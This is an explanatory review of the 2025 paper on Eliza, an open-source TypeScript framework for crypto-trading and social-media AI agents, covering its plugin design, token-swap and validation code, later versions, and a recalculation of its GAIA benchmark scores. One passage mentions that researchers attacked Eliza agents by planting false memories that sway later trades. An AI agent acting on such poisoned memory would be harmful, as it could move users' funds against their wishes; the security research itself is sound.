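# "Eliza: A Web3 friendly AI Agent Operating System": the 2025 paper, its design, its evaluation and its reception

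## What the paper is and what it claims

Eliza is an open-source software framework for building AI agents that can trade on blockchains and post on social media. In "Eliza: A Web3 friendly AI Agent Operating System", Walters, Gao and colleagues (2025) described the framework's design, compared it with its competitors and presented it as the first of its kind. Readers need some vocabulary from artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency to follow the paper.

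### Agents, frameworks and blockchains

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An AI agent uses such a model to work towards a user's goal. The model chooses and carries out a step, such as searching the web, reading a file or calling an outside service, and uses the result to choose the next one. Much of an agent's code has little to do with its particular goal. Decentralised.co's *The Framework Wars*, an industry guide to agent software, gives the example of an agent that helps doctors review medical reports. Its developer would have to handle email attachments, extract text from PDFs, pass that text to the model in the right format and keep track of the conversation. An agent framework is reusable software that supplies these common parts, so the developer can work on what is specific to the agent.

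A blockchain is a ledger of transactions. Many computers keep matching copies of it, so no single company runs it. Ethereum and Solana are two large blockchains. Tokens are the units that the ledger assigns to owners. A token can serve as money, as a stake in a project or, in the case of a non-fungible token (NFT), as a certificate for one particular item. Owners control their tokens with secret keys, and a wallet is the software that keeps those keys and signs transactions with them. Anyone who has the key can move the tokens, usually irreversibly, so giving an agent the use of a wallet is a serious step.

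Web3 is the industry's loose name for applications built on blockchains, from token trading to online games. Many of these applications use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run when a transaction calls them. People often use them to swap tokens without a broker. Autonolas, a project now known as Olas, noted in its white paper that smart contracts cannot do heavy processing, run continuously or read data from outside their own blockchain. A program that watches prices all day and then trades must therefore run elsewhere and send its transactions to the blockchain. Agents can do this.

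In January 2025 ai16z was a crypto investment project on Solana. People deposited cryptocurrency and received tokens that gave them a share in the fund's gains. At the height of the boom in agent tokens, the Blockworks newsletter article *Making sense of the AI agent meta* put the fund's assets at $23.4 million and the market value of its AI16Z token at $1.4 billion. Eliza Labs, the company behind the framework, was closely tied to the fund. On 18 December 2024 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed the code in a repository under ai16z's name. By 12 January the repository was under the name elizaOS.

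### The document and its authors

The paper appeared the same day on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. It is 20 pages long and has five figures. Walters and colleagues posted a second version on 24 January. The two files have the same listed size, so the revision was probably light. The second version is marked "Preprint. Under review."

The paper has fourteen authors. Shaw Walters and Sam Gao are listed first and second, and a footnote marks them as equal contributors. Seven authors, including both of them, list Eliza Labs as their affiliation. Most of the others work for crypto and AI companies: AI3 Labs (which Gao also lists), Heurist AI, GoPlus, Zero Gravity Labs, PipLabs and TownSquareLabs. Jerry Yan lists MIT.

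The paper is therefore largely a company's account of its own product, which is normal for software frameworks. Its authors are therefore a good source on how the parts fit together, but a weaker one on how Eliza ranks among its competitors. Heurist AI's involvement complicates this a little, because Heurist has its own framework, which the paper lists as a rival.

### The case for a special framework

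General agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGPT existed well before Eliza. Walters and colleagues argue that people in web3 need something else, and they base this argument on three needs.

The paper discusses trading first. Web3 users transfer tokens, join token launches, create NFTs and swap tokens on decentralised exchanges, on a growing number of separate blockchains. Keeping track of one portfolio across all of them is hard. Commercial trading tools such as GMGN, Dexscreener and Bull X help, but Walters and colleagues think these tools fall short for experienced users who want customisation.

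Investors also need help interpreting blockchain data. The data is public, and much of it is useful to them, such as a token's price, the number of people who hold it, the share held by "whales" (very large holders), or the total value that users have deposited in an application. Turning the raw records into advice takes skill, and doing it with a general agent framework also requires knowing how to use the framework.

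The last need is for help with social media. Crypto traders get news and tips from Twitter, Discord and Farcaster, where influential commentators post a lot, but the quality varies widely. A good agent would filter these posts, help the user judge who is credible, and talk to other users or agents on the user's behalf.

All three are needs of traders. They make a good case for software that connects to several blockchains, price data and social networks, but it is less clear that they call for a separate framework, since a developer could add the same connections to a general one. Walters and colleagues have two replies. The first is that Web3 developers mostly write in JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages of web applications, while the general frameworks in their comparison (LangGraph, AutoGPT and CAMEL) use Python. The second is that AI changes too fast for highly abstract general frameworks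 to last, so specialised, simpler software will do better. This second reply is a forecast, and the problem it describes also affects Eliza, which has to keep up with new models too.

Decentralised.co makes a more concrete case. A developer who starts from a general framework has to combine third-party libraries for smart contracts, decode raw blockchain records and manage private keys, and a mistake in any of these steps can lose money. A framework with tested parts for these tasks removes some of that risk. Decentralised.co adds that blockchains could help agents cooperate, for instance by holding a payment until a job is done, which goes beyond the three needs in the paper. It also grants that scepticism is fair, given the industry's habit of forcing web3 into every story. Decentralised.co is not neutral, since the same article invites pitches from founders who are building crypto agents.

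Practice in early 2025 did not fully fit either argument. ZerePy, one of the rivals in the paper, uses LangGraph for its decision-making, according to *ZerePy* (2024), a project page by one of its developers. RIG, another rival, is a general library whose makers left much of the blockchain work to partner projects. So web3 agents did not strictly need their own framework, but one could offer convenience, and perhaps safety, to developers who would otherwise have had to connect general agent tools to blockchains themselves.

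### The main claims

In their abstract, Walters and colleagues claim that Eliza is the "first open-source web3-friendly" agent framework and that it makes deploying web3 applications "effortless". They also claim that every aspect of it is "a regular Typescript program under the full control of its user", and that how they built the runtime, the core program that runs an agent, gives "stable performance".

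The claim about TypeScript holds for the code. Ecosyste.ms lists TypeScript as the repository's language and gives its licence as MIT, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. The claim of "full control" needs qualifying, however. The paper's sample set-up names Anthropic as the model provider, so the model that makes the decisions runs on another company's servers. Users control the software around the model and can swap the model for another, including an open one such as Llama, but they cannot dictate what it decides.

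The paper's promise of "effortless" deployment is advertising, as its own advice to developers shows. Walters and colleagues warn that money may be at stake in actions, the things an agent can do beyond replying. They call for careful design, validation and thorough error handling whenever a developer adds an action, which is justified but takes considerable effort. Under the heading "Roughness is better", they also explain that, with few engineers, they prefer a simple and slightly incomplete solution to a complete one that is hard to maintain. This design principle is sensible for a young project and candidly stated, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of effortless deployment.

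The phrase "stable performance" in the abstract is ambiguous, and each possible meaning would need a different test. It could mean that the program rarely crashes, that an agent behaves similarly on Discord and Twitter, or that an agent completes the same task as reliably on the tenth attempt as on the first.

### Was Eliza the first?

This claim can be checked against dates. Walters and colleagues name five other open-source frameworks for web3: RIG, G.A.M.E, ZerePy, Heurist and REI. The claim can still hold if all five came later. The list omits two older projects, from Fetch.ai and Olas. Ecosyste.ms gives the creation date of the code repository for most of these frameworks. For G.A.M.E, there is a log of developer sessions published by Virtuals Protocol, the company behind it. REI's release date is uncertain.

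| Framework | Date | What the date marks | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch.ai's agent framework | 21 August 2019 | start of the repository | Ecosyste.ms |
| Olas's Open Autonomy | 14 July 2021 | start of the repository | Ecosyste.ms |
| RIG | 5 June 2024 | start of the repository | Ecosyste.ms |
| Eliza | 9 July 2024 | start of the repository | Ecosyste.ms |
| Heurist | 2 December 2024 | start of the repository | Ecosyste.ms |
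| ZerePy | 19 December 2024 | date on a developer's project page | *ZerePy* |
| G.A.M.E | 19 December 2024 | preview of the code before release | Virtuals Protocol |

Eliza does fairly well on timing against the rivals on its own list. Heurist's repository is almost five months younger than Eliza's. Virtuals was still showing developers a preview of the G.A.M.E code in the week when Eliza's repository reached nearly 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. RIG's repository is a month older than Eliza's, but a repository can stay private long after it is created, so the dates don't show which of the two the public could use first, or when either could first do anything with a blockchain. The index describes RIG as a general tool for building agents in the programming language Rust and doesn't mention crypto.

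The older projects are a bigger problem for the claim. Fetch.ai, a British company, began its framework for "autonomous economic agents" in 2019, five years before Eliza, and released it under an open-source licence. Its developer slides from October of that year, *Building with Fetch.ai* (2019), already place these agents in "web3.0". *Trading Agent Competition with Autonomous Economic Agents*, a 2021 conference paper by Minarsch, Hosseini and colleagues, describes the framework's native support for public blockchains and smart contracts. Walters and colleagues, in the Eliza paper, combine agents with blockchains because traders need agents. Minarsch and colleagues give nearly the opposite reason. They suggest that agents, which had found only limited practical use after decades of research, lacked a form of digital money of their own.

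Olas followed with Open Autonomy. Autonolas' *Build your own Autonomous Services* (2022) announced its open-source release on 15 June 2022, eleven months after the repository was started. Open Autonomy builds on a fork (a separately maintained copy) of Fetch.ai's framework. The announcement describes the intended users as "Any developer in web3, really!" SiliconANGLE's *Valory raises $4M to unlock software-driven autonomy for blockchain apps* (2022) reported that Valory, the company that develops Open Autonomy, raised $4 million that October to build open-source tools of this kind.

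Both frameworks are open source, serve web3 and are for building agents, so the claim to be first is false in the ordinary sense of its words.

Walters and colleagues do have a defence, because they define an AI agent as a system with a large language model at its core. The agents that Minarsch and colleagues describe work differently. In their trading competition, each agent has a utility function that scores its holdings by adding its money to a weighted logarithm of the number of units of each good, so each further unit adds less than the one before. A basic agent sells a unit for no less than the score it would lose and buys one for no more than the score it would gain. A more advanced agent estimates, for each good and each price from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.2, how likely the other side is to accept, and updates the estimate after every acceptance or refusal. Neither kind can read a Twitter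 thread or take an instruction in plain English, and Eliza's whole appeal depends on such abilities.

The difference is real, but the words "open-source web3-friendly" do not express it. Even if the claim mentioned language models, "first" would need care, because Fetch.ai's framework let developers supply their own strategies, and those could consult a language model. It would be safer to say that Eliza was among the first open-source frameworks built around large language models to offer blockchain functions, and that it was the first of them to draw a mass following. There is good evidence for the second part. On the day the paper appeared, Eliza's repository had 11,087 stars, more than twice as many as 25 days earlier, and other users had copied it 3,018 times. Heurist's repository had 65 stars twelve days later, and Fetch.ai's had only 220 by April 2025, after more than five years. Stars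 are easy to give, and some of Eliza's may have come from people more interested in the AI16Z token than in the code, but Blockworks also called Eliza the leading agent framework.

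## How an Eliza agent works

Walters and colleagues designed Eliza for web3 developers first, so they chose TypeScript, which lets people who build crypto websites add an agent to an existing project in the language they already use. They also made the system modular. A small core runs the agent, and the code for each blockchain, social network or AI service is in a plugin that anyone can write and publish. A developer can then add a new blockchain without changing the core, and a fault in one plugin should do less damage elsewhere.

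The remaining principle, "Roughness is better", is to prefer a simple system with gaps. Plugin authors have to fill many of those gaps, which matters most when an agent handles money.

### From message to reply

The runtime starts by loading a character file. The developer uses this file to set the agent's name, personality, background knowledge and writing style, and to choose the model. The file also lists the agent's clients, which connect it to platforms such as Discord and X. Two agents can run the same code and differ only in their character files.

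The model receives the character description as text, which influences its behavior but can't enforce a rule. The model will probably follow an instruction in the character file such as "never risk more than a tenth of the wallet", but a limit in the code that makes the trade is much more reliable.

Suppose a Discord user writes "Swap 2 SOL for PINE" to an agent that controls a wallet. SOL is Solana's own currency, and PINE is an invented token. elizaOS, the organisation that publishes the framework, documents a sequence that runs roughly like this:

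1. The Discord client passes the message to the runtime, which saves it in the agent's database.
2. Providers add context. The wallet provider, for instance, supplies the total value of the wallet and a list of what it holds.
3. The model reads the message, the context and the character description, and picks one or more actions, in this case the swap.
4. The runtime runs the action's handler, the ordinary code that does the work.
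5. Evaluators go over the exchange and save anything worth remembering, such as the user's taste for small tokens.
6. The agent sends its reply through the client.

The model only chooses an action, and the handler contacts the blockchain and signs the transaction. The model has only the information that the providers and the memory supply, and some of it can be out of date. In a later version of the Solana plugin, described in elizaOS's *Developer Guide*, the wallet data refreshes about every two minutes, which is a long time in the market for small tokens. But the swap itself uses a fresh price quote.

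Evaluators are optional. Walters and colleagues suggest using them to extract facts, track progress towards a goal and check that the agent handles unusual cases. Without them, the agent still has its saved messages but no extracted facts. The agent uses the facts that evaluators save as context for later messages, so a false memory can influence a later trade. Security researchers have since attacked ElizaOS agents in this way.

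### How the agent recognises a request

Users rarely ask for an action by its exact name, so Eliza gives each action a list of synonyms, which the code calls "similes". The swap action, for example, is named EXECUTE_SWAP and has the synonyms SWAP_TOKENS, TOKEN_SWAP and TRADE_TOKENS. Any of the four names can trigger the same code.

Eliza searches the agent's memory by meaning to handle messages that depend on an earlier conversation, such as "get rid of the pine stuff I bought last week", where synonyms don't help. It converts each stored text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then converts the new message the same way and retrieves the stored texts whose vectors are closest. If the search finds last week's purchase of PINE, the model can choose a swap and identify the right token.

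Walters and colleagues call the result robust, but they don't report how often the model picks the right action. Some of the synonyms are very broad. The list for the image-generation action ends with MAKE_A, which fits "make a picture" and "make a payment" equally well, so the model has to use context to tell them apart. The model is supposed to answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the text and the chosen actions. If it returns plain text instead, later versions of the runtime treat the text as a simple reply, as elizaOS explains in the notes to its Python version.

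### Plugins

In the code, a plugin is an object with a name, a description and five optional lists: actions, providers, evaluators, services and clients. Services are shared tools, such as a web browser, a PDF reader or a speech transcriber. The image-generation plugin in the paper has only one action, while the general-purpose "node" plugin has only services. When the agent starts, the runtime loads each plugin and registers its contents, and the model can then choose the new actions.

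The paper lists plugins for pictures, video and NFTs, for payments and trading through the crypto exchange Coinbase, and for about a dozen blockchains or families of blockchains. Plugins can also provide basic behaviour. In 2025, elizaOS's *What are Actions?* listed 13 actions in the standard "bootstrap" plugin, including replying, ignoring a message, muting a channel and changing a user's role. The sample request for changing a role is "Make me admin", which shows that an action can need a careful check even when no money is involved.

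### The token swap in the paper

Walters and colleagues present their Solana plugin as a good example for developers who want to connect another blockchain. It has six actions, including token swaps and transfers. Before a swap, the agent looks up a trust score, which should keep it away from bad tokens. The score is based on the token's past performance and the record of whoever recommended it. The code calculates a risk score and a consistency score from these data and combines them.

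Here is how that might work for PINE, using an invented scale and invented numbers. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that higher is better, and that the agent's minimum is 60. PINE gets 30 for risk because its price has swung wildly, but 80 for consistency because the person who recommended it has a good record. If the two scores count equally, the trust score is (30 + 80) / 2 = 55, which is below 60, so the action returns "false" and the agent should not make the swap. If consistency counts twice as much as risk, the trust score is (30 + 2 × 80) / 3, or about 63, and PINE passes. A score of exactly 60 would also pass, because the code rejects only scores below the minimum.

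The weighting can therefore decide the outcome, but the paper omits it. The printed code has only a comment, "calculates final trust score", where it should combine the two scores. The paper doesn't give the minimum either. The plugin's printed settings include one for slippage, the gap between the quoted price and the price the trader gets, but none for trust.

The swap action has a larger gap: it has no code to request a price or to build, sign or send a transaction. It only fetches the trust score, compares it with the minimum and returns "true" or "false". The code passes the swap details to the trust check in a variable called "params", which it never defines, so the function would not run as printed. It also never uses its tool for messaging the user, so a user whose swap failed the check would get no message from this code.

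The printed function only checks whether a swap should go ahead, using a formula that the paper does not print. Papers often shorten code, and the working plugin must have contained more than this. But Walters and colleagues mark their cuts with dots in other examples and not here, so a reader could easily mistake the function for a complete swap.

In the later *Developer Guide*, the swap action gets a quote from Jupiter, a service that searches Solana's exchanges for a good price, then signs the transaction, sends it and waits for confirmation. The guide's code for this action contains no trust score. The model uses the conversation to fill in which token to sell, how much of it (which can be "all"), which token to buy and how much slippage to accept. elizaOS recommends a maximum slippage of 5% and asks developers to get the user's confirmation when slippage is high, but the sample code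 enforces neither. The code is also abridged, so the actual plugin may have behaved differently.

### Who checks a transaction

An action can also have a validate function, which decides whether the action may run. The printed swap action has none. The image-generation action has one, but it only checks that the agent has an access key for at least one image service. The transfer action in the *Developer Guide* similarly checks that the agent has a private key, which confirms that the agent can send money but not that it should.

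The validation checks in elizaOS's developer documentation are also weak. In the simplest example, the validate function always returns true. In a more careful example, for sending tokens, it checks that the message contains "send" and "0x", the characters at the start of an Ethereum address. A message that reads "Do not send anything to 0x..." would pass. The model would probably select another action, but in that case the model, not the validate function, would prevent the transfer.

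Walters and colleagues leave validation to whoever writes the action, even when the action moves money. This follows from the modular design, since the core team cannot know the risks of every blockchain and exchange that a plugin might use. But the core could impose general limits on every plugin, such as a daily spending cap or a request for confirmation above a certain amount. In August 2026, elizaOS advertised wallet operations "with approval boundaries", so the project seems to have moved in this direction.

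### Later versions and the missing workflow system

The paper lists three limitations: Eliza has no explicit workflow system, running many agents is costly, and developers can use only TypeScript. The project worked on all three in 2025 and 2026. elizaOS (2025) released what it called "Eliza v2" around the end of May 2025, but numbered it 1.0.1 and 1.0.2. Version 2.0.0 reached beta in May 2026, according to elizaOS's *Intel* (2026). NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v2.0.3*, an entry on a site that tracks software releases, describes version 2.0.3 as a stable production release. elizaOS now keeps the original version, which the paper describes, in a separate archive for old code.

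A workflow is a series of steps that a developer fixes in advance, such as collecting data from several sources every morning and summarising it. Walters and colleagues concede that workflows are hard to set up in Eliza and recommend Dify and Coze, two tools with graphical workflow editors, to users who need them.

In July 2025 elizaOS (2025) introduced action chaining, which lets an agent carry out several actions in a row and use the result of one in the next. A trading agent could look up a price, work out how much to buy and place the order. The model decides the sequence of steps each time, so a chain is not a fixed workflow. According to elizaOS's *Multi-Step Action Planning*, the remaining steps go ahead by default after one fails, and each action has to check whether the earlier ones worked. If the price lookup fails and the order action lacks that check, the agent could place an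 order based on missing data. The project's draft announcement called action chaining "a single atomic workflow", but in computing "atomic" normally means that either all the steps take effect or none do.

Task workers, which are pieces of code that run in the background once or at a set interval, come closer to what the paper said was missing. elizaOS's *Background Tasks* gives hourly data collection and daily summaries as examples. One task can start the next, so a developer can set the whole sequence in code. People who don't want to write code can use n8n, a separate tool for automating workflows. elizaOS's *n8n Workflow Plugin* describes how an agent can create, start, stop and delete n8n workflows in response to chat messages. At first the agent deployed a new workflow in a single step. In January 2026 elizaOS added a draft, a preview and a confirmation, so users can catch a misunderstanding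 before the workflow runs (elizaOS, 2026).

These additions largely remove the first limitation, though part of the solution is still to connect Eliza to another company's workflow tool, which is similar to the paper's original advice.

### The cost of running many agents

Walters and colleagues write that the runtime needs further work because context and memory requirements "scale exponentially" with many agents. This is in some tension with the abstract, where they credit the runtime with stable performance. "Exponentially" is probably loose wording. If each agent in a group posts one message and reads everyone else's, three agents make 6 readings in total, ten make 90, and n make n × (n − 1). That is quadratic growth, which is much slower than exponential growth but still expensive when each reading requires a paid model call.

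Several later changes should help. In May 2025 elizaOS (2025) announced that several characters could share one running copy of the software and keep their memories. The release at the end of that month made searching stored knowledge "significantly faster", though the announcement gave no figure. In June elizaOS (2025) turned the message server into a separate program and fixed loops in which agents interfered with one another. The current runtime also reuses context it has already assembled, and its parts share a single copy of each service. A newer edition of the elizaOS guide to background tasks describes a queue that limits how many jobs run at once and retries those that fail.

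Most of these changes reduce the computing work around the model, but they do less to reduce the work of the model calls themselves. If an agent has to read 90 messages, the model still has to process them. elizaOS also advises developers to clear stored context periodically and monitor how much memory their agents use.

### Python and Rust

Eliza puts web3 developers first, which makes it less convenient for AI researchers, most of whom work in Python. Walters and colleagues say that supporting more languages, particularly Python and Rust, is essential for Eliza's growth.

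For a while the project seemed likely to deliver this. In January 2026 Shaw Walters announced an Eliza 2.0 in TypeScript, Rust and Python, as elizaOS (2026) reported. The three versions would share a basic design, and an agent written in one language could use plugins written in another. A Rust version of the core came out on 7 February, according to the Rust documentation site Docs.rs. The project also published a Python version, marked as a pre-release that might not be stable. The proposed change to bring all three languages into the main code was still open on 13 February, when elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026) called it a "major architectural shift".

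The project reversed course within three months. In early May, a reorganisation added about 1.3 million lines to the repository and deleted about 249,000. As part of this, elizaOS removed what it called "legacy Rust and Python components", although the code was only a few months old, and described the removal as a clean-up. Maintaining three versions means doing much of the work three times, which is a heavy load for a small team. By August 2026, elizaOS was again describing its product as a TypeScript framework, so the language limitation that Walters and colleagues admitted in January 2025 still applied.

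## How the paper compared Eliza with other frameworks

Walters and colleagues give five pieces of evidence for Eliza: a table of features, developer ratings, a public benchmark score, a checklist for web3 agents and a figure about the framework's partners. Only the benchmark score measures how well Eliza does a task, and it is the least favorable to Eliza of the five.

### The feature table

The paper first compares Eliza with three general frameworks. LangGraph lets developers define an agent's steps as a graph, AutoGPT was an early attempt at an agent that works unattended, and CAMEL came out of research on agents that talk to one another.

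| Framework | Language | Workflow | Web3 | Social media | Several agents | Human in the loop | GitHub Trending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Python | Manual | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AutoGPT | Python | Manual | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| CAMEL | Python | Manual | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Eliza | TypeScript | Manual, automatic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

"Human in the loop" means that a person can approve or correct the agent's work before it continues. Eliza is the only framework with a tick in every column that uses ticks, and AutoGPT lacks only the tick for web3. Walters and colleagues don't explain their criteria for a tick.

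The missing criteria matter most for LangGraph, which gets crosses for social media and web3. The crosses are probably fair if a tick means that the framework comes with ready-made connections. But if a tick means only that developers can use the framework for that purpose, the web3 cross is wrong, as ZerePy's use of LangGraph shows.

The language entry for LangGraph is incomplete, because its developer, LangChain, had released a JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, in 2024. This weakens the argument that web3 developers need Eliza because the general frameworks are in Python. A developer who wanted to stay in TypeScript could have used LangGraph and added the blockchain code.

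The "GitHub Trending" column reflects popularity, since GitHub's Trending page lists projects that have recently gained many stars. A mature framework with steady use can easily be absent from the page while a new one with a popular token is at the top.

The workflow column is the hardest to defend. It lists Eliza as having both manual and automatic workflows and the other three frameworks as having only manual ones. Yet Walters and colleagues name the lack of a workflow system as one of Eliza's limitations. By "automatic" they may mean that the model chooses the next action itself, but an AutoGPT agent does that too.

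### Ratings by developers

To compare Eliza with other web3 frameworks, Walters and colleagues collected ratings from "over 50+ AI researchers and senior blockchain developers", who scored Eliza, RIG, G.A.M.E, ZerePy, Heurist and REI from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). They report that Eliza scored highest on model providers, chain compatibility, functionality and social media.

"Eliza: A Web3 friendly AI Agent Operating System" calls the ratings subjective but doesn't explain how the raters were found or what they were asked. It also describes them inconsistently, mentioning AI researchers in the main text but only senior developers in the chart's caption. If the raters came from among Eliza's contributors, a high score for Eliza would be unsurprising.

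Also, few raters were likely to know all six frameworks well. ZerePy, G.A.M.E and Heurist were only weeks old when the paper appeared, and Eliza was far better known, so some raters may have been comparing a framework they used with others they had only heard of.

Heurist was both a rival and a co-author's employer, which is also awkward. This could have made the comparison fairer, since a rival had an employee among the authors, or made the authors less inclined to examine a partner's product closely. Without knowing the method, readers can't tell whether it had either effect.

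For two of the four indicators, the paper could have counted the model providers and blockchains each framework supports instead of relying on opinions. A dated table of those counts would have let readers check the result, and Eliza might well have come out ahead, given its long list of plugins. Ratings make more sense for qualities that are hard to count, such as how easy a framework is to learn.

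### What GAIA tests

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general AI assistants. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) set out to write questions that are simple but tedious for people and hard for AI systems. Each question has one short correct answer, usually a number or a few words, so a program can mark the responses, and it gives no partial credit.

The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. One example is how many patients had enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The answer is 90, and the person who wrote the question took eight minutes to find it. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. In one of them, the assistant starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. It has to identify the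 one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts that this person joined, and work out who in that group spent the least time in space and how long that was, to the nearest minute.

Human annotators answered 92% of the questions correctly. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 15% correctly, even though Mialon and colleagues picked suitable plugins for it by hand.

GAIA is a reasonable test of whether an agent can search, read files and sustain a line of reasoning, but it doesn't test what Eliza is for. It involves no wallets or trades, and Mialon and colleagues chose not to require anything on a website beyond clicking, so an assistant never has to post a comment or upload a file. An Eliza agent's GAIA score therefore doesn't show whether it can trade well.

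### Eliza's score

Walters and colleagues ran three Eliza agents on each question and let them vote on the answer. If two agents answered the acne question with 90 and one with 60, the group's answer would be 90. Voting helps when the agents make different mistakes, but not when they all misread the same web page. It also multiplies the number of model calls.

Eliza answered 32.21% of the questions correctly at Level 1, 21.70% at Level 2 and 4.36% at Level 3. Walters and colleagues give its average as 19.42%. That puts it just above GPTSwarm, an academic framework for groups of agents, but well below OpenAI's GPT-4o model and Google's Langfun agent.

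These averages are not comparable as printed. For Eliza and GPTSwarm, the average is the plain mean of the three levels: (32.21 + 21.70 + 4.36) / 3 = 19.42. But Level 3 has far fewer questions than Level 2, so a plain mean gives the hardest questions too much weight. The averages for GPT-4o and Langfun fit the usual method of dividing correct answers by total questions. The last column of the table below shows the averages for all four systems calculated that way.

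| System | Average in the paper | Method it fits | Share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliza | 19.42% | mean of the three levels | about 22.2% |
| GPTSwarm | 18.45% | mean of the three levels | about 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | share of all questions | 29% |
| Langfun | 49.33% | share of all questions | 49.33% |

The recalculation depends on how many questions each level has. According to Mialon and colleagues, the full benchmark has 146 at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3. *Agent KB* (2025) and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) both report that GAIA's public validation set has 53, 86 and 26. That leaves 93, 159 and 49 for the test set, whose answers are secret. These add up to 301, one more than the 300 that Mialon and colleagues said they would withhold. The right total here is 300, because Langfun's average of 49.33% is 148 out of 300, and no whole number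 out of 301 gives that figure. The scores in the paper fit 48 questions at Level 3, so Eliza's average is (93 × 32.21 + 159 × 21.70 + 48 × 4.36) / 300, or about 22.2%. Using 49 instead would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The paper understates Eliza's result by almost three points. The correction doesn't change the ranking, and Eliza is still about seven points behind GPT-4o.

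The mistake probably came from *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used a plain mean for its own system and the share of all questions answered correctly for most of the systems it was compared with. This understated GPTSwarm's score by nearly three points. Walters and colleagues repeat GPTSwarm's 18.45% and also use a plain mean for Eliza.

### Different questions and an unnamed model

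The rows in the table also come from different sets of questions. Zhuge and colleagues used the validation set and ran GPTSwarm five times. Their percentages fit this. At Level 1, for example, 81 correct answers out of 265 is 30.57%, and they report 30.56%. The averages for GPT-4o and Langfun fit the test set. Hugging Face, which hosts GAIA, has published validation results for GPT-4 and AutoGPT. These match the figures in the GPTSwarm paper but not those that Walters and colleagues give for the same two systems.

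It is harder to tell which question set Eliza's own score came from. Its Level 1 score of 32.21% can't come from a single complete run on either set, since 17 correct answers out of 53 on the validation set would be 32.08%, and 30 out of 93 on the test set would be 32.26%. The score may be an average of many runs, or some questions may be missing. Weighting Eliza's results by the number of validation questions at each level would give an overall score of 22.3%, so the choice of set has little effect on the weighting. However, one set's questions could still be harder than the other's.

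Eliza's lead over GPTSwarm is too small to mean much. If both had answered the 165 questions in the validation set, the gap would be about one percentage point, or fewer than two questions. GPTSwarm's Level 1 score had a standard deviation of 3.25 points over its five runs, about twice Eliza's lead at that level.

Eliza compares slightly better with a GPTSwarm group of the same size. GPTSwarm's main result came from seven agents, but Zhuge and colleagues also tested smaller groups on the Level 1 questions. One agent got 25.66%, three agents that voted got 28.30%, and seven got 30.56%. Three Eliza agents beat three GPTSwarm agents by about four points, or two questions out of 53. But GPTSwarm was eleven months old by then, and Zhuge and colleagues had run GAIA without its main feature, the automatic tuning of how agents work together.

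More importantly, Walters and colleagues don't name the model behind Eliza, and on GAIA the model often matters more than the framework. Hugging Face reported that its agent software scored 17.0% with Llama 3 in May 2024 and 44.2% with GPT-4o seven weeks later. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one general-purpose agent scored 49.7% with GPT-4.1 and 64.8% with Claude Opus 4.

Eliza's score of 22% is hard to interpret without knowing which model it used. GPTSwarm ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. If Eliza used a newer model, that alone could explain its small lead over GPTSwarm. If it used GPT-4o, it did worse than another system with the same model, which would suggest that the framework lowered its score. If it used a small, cheap model, 22% might be a respectable result.

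A fair test of a framework would hold the model constant. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which studies the software around five models, shows how much care this takes. The evaluation software had to be modified so that a Google model could use the same combination of tools as the others. Walters and colleagues could have run a simpler test by giving one model the same questions through Eliza, through LangGraph and without a framework.

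### "Moderate performance"

Walters and colleagues describe Eliza's result on GAIA as "moderate performance". That is candid for a paper that elsewhere calls Eliza "premier" and "pioneering", but a little generous for January 2025. Of the fifteen validation results Hugging Face lists for 2024, up to October, twelve are above 22.3% and the best is 47.3%. In late December, McKinney (2024) announced in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* that his company's agent had reached 65%.

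AI systems have since scored much higher on the benchmark. By June 2026, the top test-set score on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* was 93.36%, achieved by a CustomGPT.ai system that combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The system matched or beat the human annotators at all three levels, scoring 97.85%, 91.82% and 87.76%. The leaderboard shows only each system's best run, so typical results may be lower. Hugging Face has closed its leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative".

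Much of the rise in GAIA scores since the paper is probably due to better models, which an Eliza agent can use too. The 2025 score is therefore a poor guide to how well an Eliza agent could do on GAIA now.

### A "Turing test" for web3

GAIA has no blockchain tasks, so a test of web3 skills would be more relevant to Eliza. Walters and colleagues propose one, a three-stage checklist that developers could use to measure an agent's progress. They call it a "Turing test", although in Alan Turing's original version a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

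The idea is useful, but the paper reports no scores on it for Eliza or any other framework, so it remains a proposal. Getting scores would not have been especially hard. Blockchains have test networks, where tokens are worthless and mistakes lose no money. The team could have given each framework the same model, a wallet on a test network and fifty requests, such as swapping half of one token for another or refusing a transfer to a suspicious address. The number of requests handled correctly would be a better measure of a web3 framework than any result on GAIA.

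Such a test would also have covered the risky part of the software, the actions that move money. The token swap code shows how much depends on what an action checks first. A checklist can include safety checks, but only a trial would show whether an agent carries them out when a user phrases a request oddly.

### Partners worth $20 billion

As evidence of adoption, the paper says Eliza's partners are together worth more than $20 billion. This figure measures the size of the partners, not how much they use Eliza. A blockchain project with a market value of $5 billion would add $5 billion to the total even if it had only paid one developer to write a plugin that nobody installed, while a $1 million startup that ran its whole business on Eliza would add only $1 million.

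Crypto valuations make the figure even less reliable. A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation, so it can halve in a few weeks without any change in what the project does. The total for a group of partners can rise or fall by billions while their use of Eliza stays the same.

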